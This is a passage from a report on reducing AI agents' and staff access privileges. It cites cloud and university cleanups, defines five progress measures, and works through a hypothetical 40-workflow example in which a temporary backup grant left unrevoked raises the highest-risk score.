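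Unused applications can be deleted on a much larger scale. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push* reports that Microsoft removed some 730,000 of them. This figure isn't comparable with Kannan's, because unused applications don't have to be redesigned.

Segment's results concern employees, not agents. Li reports that 60% of privileged access had gone unused in the previous 30 days. After the company introduced temporary access, the number of people with privileged access fell by 90%. The 90% figure counts people who had access at one moment, and more people used it over a month. An attacker would find fewer privileged accounts at any given time, but nearly as many people as before may still have been able to get access when they needed it.

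Universities have restricted outside apps that connect to staff and student accounts. Hadi, Caltech's information security chief, announced restrictions on more than 1,300 unapproved Google apps and warned that some might stop working. Users could request a review of any app they relied on. The University of York's *Removing high-risk app access to University Google accounts* (2025) describes a slower approach. The university blocked new connections in August 2024 and began removing existing high-risk apps the following April, judging assistive technologies case by case. Blocking new connections first keeps the number of high-risk apps from growing while administrators deal with the existing ones.

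Neither these accounts nor those from Netflix and Yelp report how many tasks failed or how many users lost something they needed. McPeak did expect that Netflix would eventually break something, and he described a one-button way to restore earlier permissions. None of the accounts measures the narrowing of AI agents' access. An organization therefore has no published failure rate to plan around and should count failures from its first change.

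### Measuring progress across 40 workflows

Five measures cover most of what an owner needs to know:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full-access share | Workflows with at least one full-access grant ÷ all workflows in the inventory | Leaves out agents that nobody has found |
| Unused permissions | Permissions not used in the past 13 months ÷ permissions held | Treats trivial and dangerous permissions alike |
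| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to revoke, or an employee's last day, to the first refusal of a real request | A good median can hide a few very slow cases |
| Tasks broken by narrowing | Tasks that failed because the agent lacked access it needed ÷ tasks attempted | Stays at zero if nobody narrows anything |
| Exceptions past their date | Approved exceptions whose end date has passed while the access still works | Looks perfect if exceptions have no dates |

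Unused permissions are easy to count on cloud platforms. In *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, Moolrajani (2023) shows one role dropping from 763 permissions to 618 after those for unused resource types were removed, then to 476 after other unused permissions were removed. This 38% reduction doesn't show whether the most dangerous permissions are among the 476 that remain.

Suppose a company has 40 workflows, including the three used as examples throughout this report. It has narrowed the support-triage agent's grants but not yet those of the sales-report or coding agents. It has also replaced administrator access with read access in 12 other workflows.

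| Workflows | Number | Score of each before | Score of each after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage | 1 | 48 | 6.17 |
| Sales report | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Coding | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Database maintenance | 1 | 27 | 54 |
| Narrowed from administrator to read access | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Others | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** | **565** | **262.17** |

The company then reports its progress. Here, a grant counts as full access if it covers a whole system and includes administering it.

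| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows with a full-access grant | 14 of 40 (35%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Unused permissions | 1,800 of 2,400 (75%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Time to revoke, median | 6 days | 3 hours |
| Time to revoke, longest | 31 days | 4 days |
| Tasks broken by narrowing | Not applicable | 24 of 12,000 (0.2%) |
| Exceptions past their date | No dates recorded | 2 |
| Average score | 14.1 | 6.6 |
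| Highest score | 48 | 54 |

The average score fell by 54%, but the most dangerous workflow now scores higher than any did before. The database-maintenance agent already had administrator access to the customer database, which scored 27 points. When it failed to restore a table, an administrator gave it full control of the backups for a week to fix the problem. That access added another 27 points, and nobody removed it when the week ended. Previously, if the agent had deleted the database, the company could have restored it from the backups, but now the agent can delete the backups too.

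The full-access share also improved, because it counts this workflow only once no matter how many full-access grants it has. It doesn't count the sales-report agent, even though that agent can change every customer record.

Two rows of the report do show the problem. The highest score rose, and the backup access is one of the two overdue exceptions. A progress report should therefore list the highest-scoring workflows, every overdue exception and every agent that can cause irreversible harm, along with the person responsible for each.
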